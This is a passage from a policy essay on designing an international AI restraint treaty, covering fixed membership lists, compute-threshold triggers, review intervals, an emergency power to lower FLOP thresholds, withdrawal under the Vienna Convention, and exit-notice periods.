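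A fixed list is the simplest to apply, since nobody can dispute whether a named country is on it. But it becomes outdated quickly, and a state with a veto will seldom vote to give it up. An expiry date helps with both problems. Forethought's draft treaty makes its own arrangements interim and requires permanent ones to replace them within five years of the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. Drafters of a restraint agreement could similarly let council seats lapse after a few years unless the members renewed them.

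An automatic trigger, which changes a state's status when a measurement crosses a threshold, works well for states that have already joined. The draft by Scher and colleagues would make each party update its register of large chip clusters at least every 90 days. A party whose register passed 30,000 H100-equivalents could move straight into a stricter class of inspection, without a vote. It might leave that class only after a year below 15,000, so that a state near the threshold did not repeatedly change class.

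A trigger can do less about states outside the agreement because, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot impose obligations on a state that has not consented. The trigger could instead oblige members to act, for example by stopping chip exports to any outsider that passed the 30,000 threshold, though members would have only a rough estimate of when that happened.

Periodic review leaves more room for judgement. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the compute threshold. Scher and colleagues propose a review conference every three years, though they say it may need to be more frequent. The table shows the smallest stock a state could have at one review and still reach 30,000 H100-equivalents by the next, if its stock grew as fast as world capacity did in the year to mid-2026.

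| Time between reviews | Stock that could grow to 30,000 by the next review |
|---|---|
| 90 days | About 24,000 |
| 1 year | About 11,500 |
| 3 years | About 1,700 |

If reviews were three years apart, the delegates would have to watch almost every country with a national supercomputer. A government that built as fast as the quickest company could start from nothing after one annual meeting and finish a large data centre eight months before the next.

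New algorithms can make a list outdated even faster than construction can. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. After another such jump, about 4,200 H100s could do work that previously took 30,000. States that meet only once a year might not learn of the change until many months later.

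The draft therefore includes an emergency procedure. A technical body tests models that developers have trained within the limits. If it finds that small runs are producing dangerous models, its Director-General can lower the FLOP thresholds immediately, and can also change the size of cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of banned research. Any change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto it.

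The emergency power covers thresholds but not membership. Adding a seat to the council would still require a formal amendment, which the council adopts by consensus. Other parties can recommend amendments but cannot block them.

Drafters could tie the membership cut-off to the training limit, for instance by defining it as the number of chips that can reach the limit in 100 days. At a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the cut-off would be 290 H100s. If the Director-General lowered the limit to 3 × 10²³, the cut-off would fall to 87 on the same day. This link would be reasonable for assigning duties but dangerous for assigning vetoes, because one official could then create new veto-holders by lowering the limit.

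A badly outdated list may also give members grounds to leave. The Vienna Convention allows a state to withdraw from a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. Finke thinks a likely case is an outsider gaining a realistic chance to develop more advanced AI than the signatories have. A treaty procedure for dealing with newcomers would make it harder for a government to claim that nobody had foreseen one.

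The treaty's exit clause would probably matter more. Finke proposes four months' notice, which is as long as the fastest construction of a data centre. Scher and colleagues require twelve months, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Their terms make leaving much less attractive, but they could also hold members to their limits for eight months after a fast-building outsider had finished its data centre.

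Over a long enough period, a list based on hardware may stop working even if it is revised. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that algorithmic improvements are likely to let people develop superintelligence on widely accessible machines, even if states agree to restrictions and monitoring. Scher and colleagues see the same danger if algorithmic progress continues, and doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers. A list based on chip counts would then have to include nearly every country, and the agreement would depend on its limits on research.
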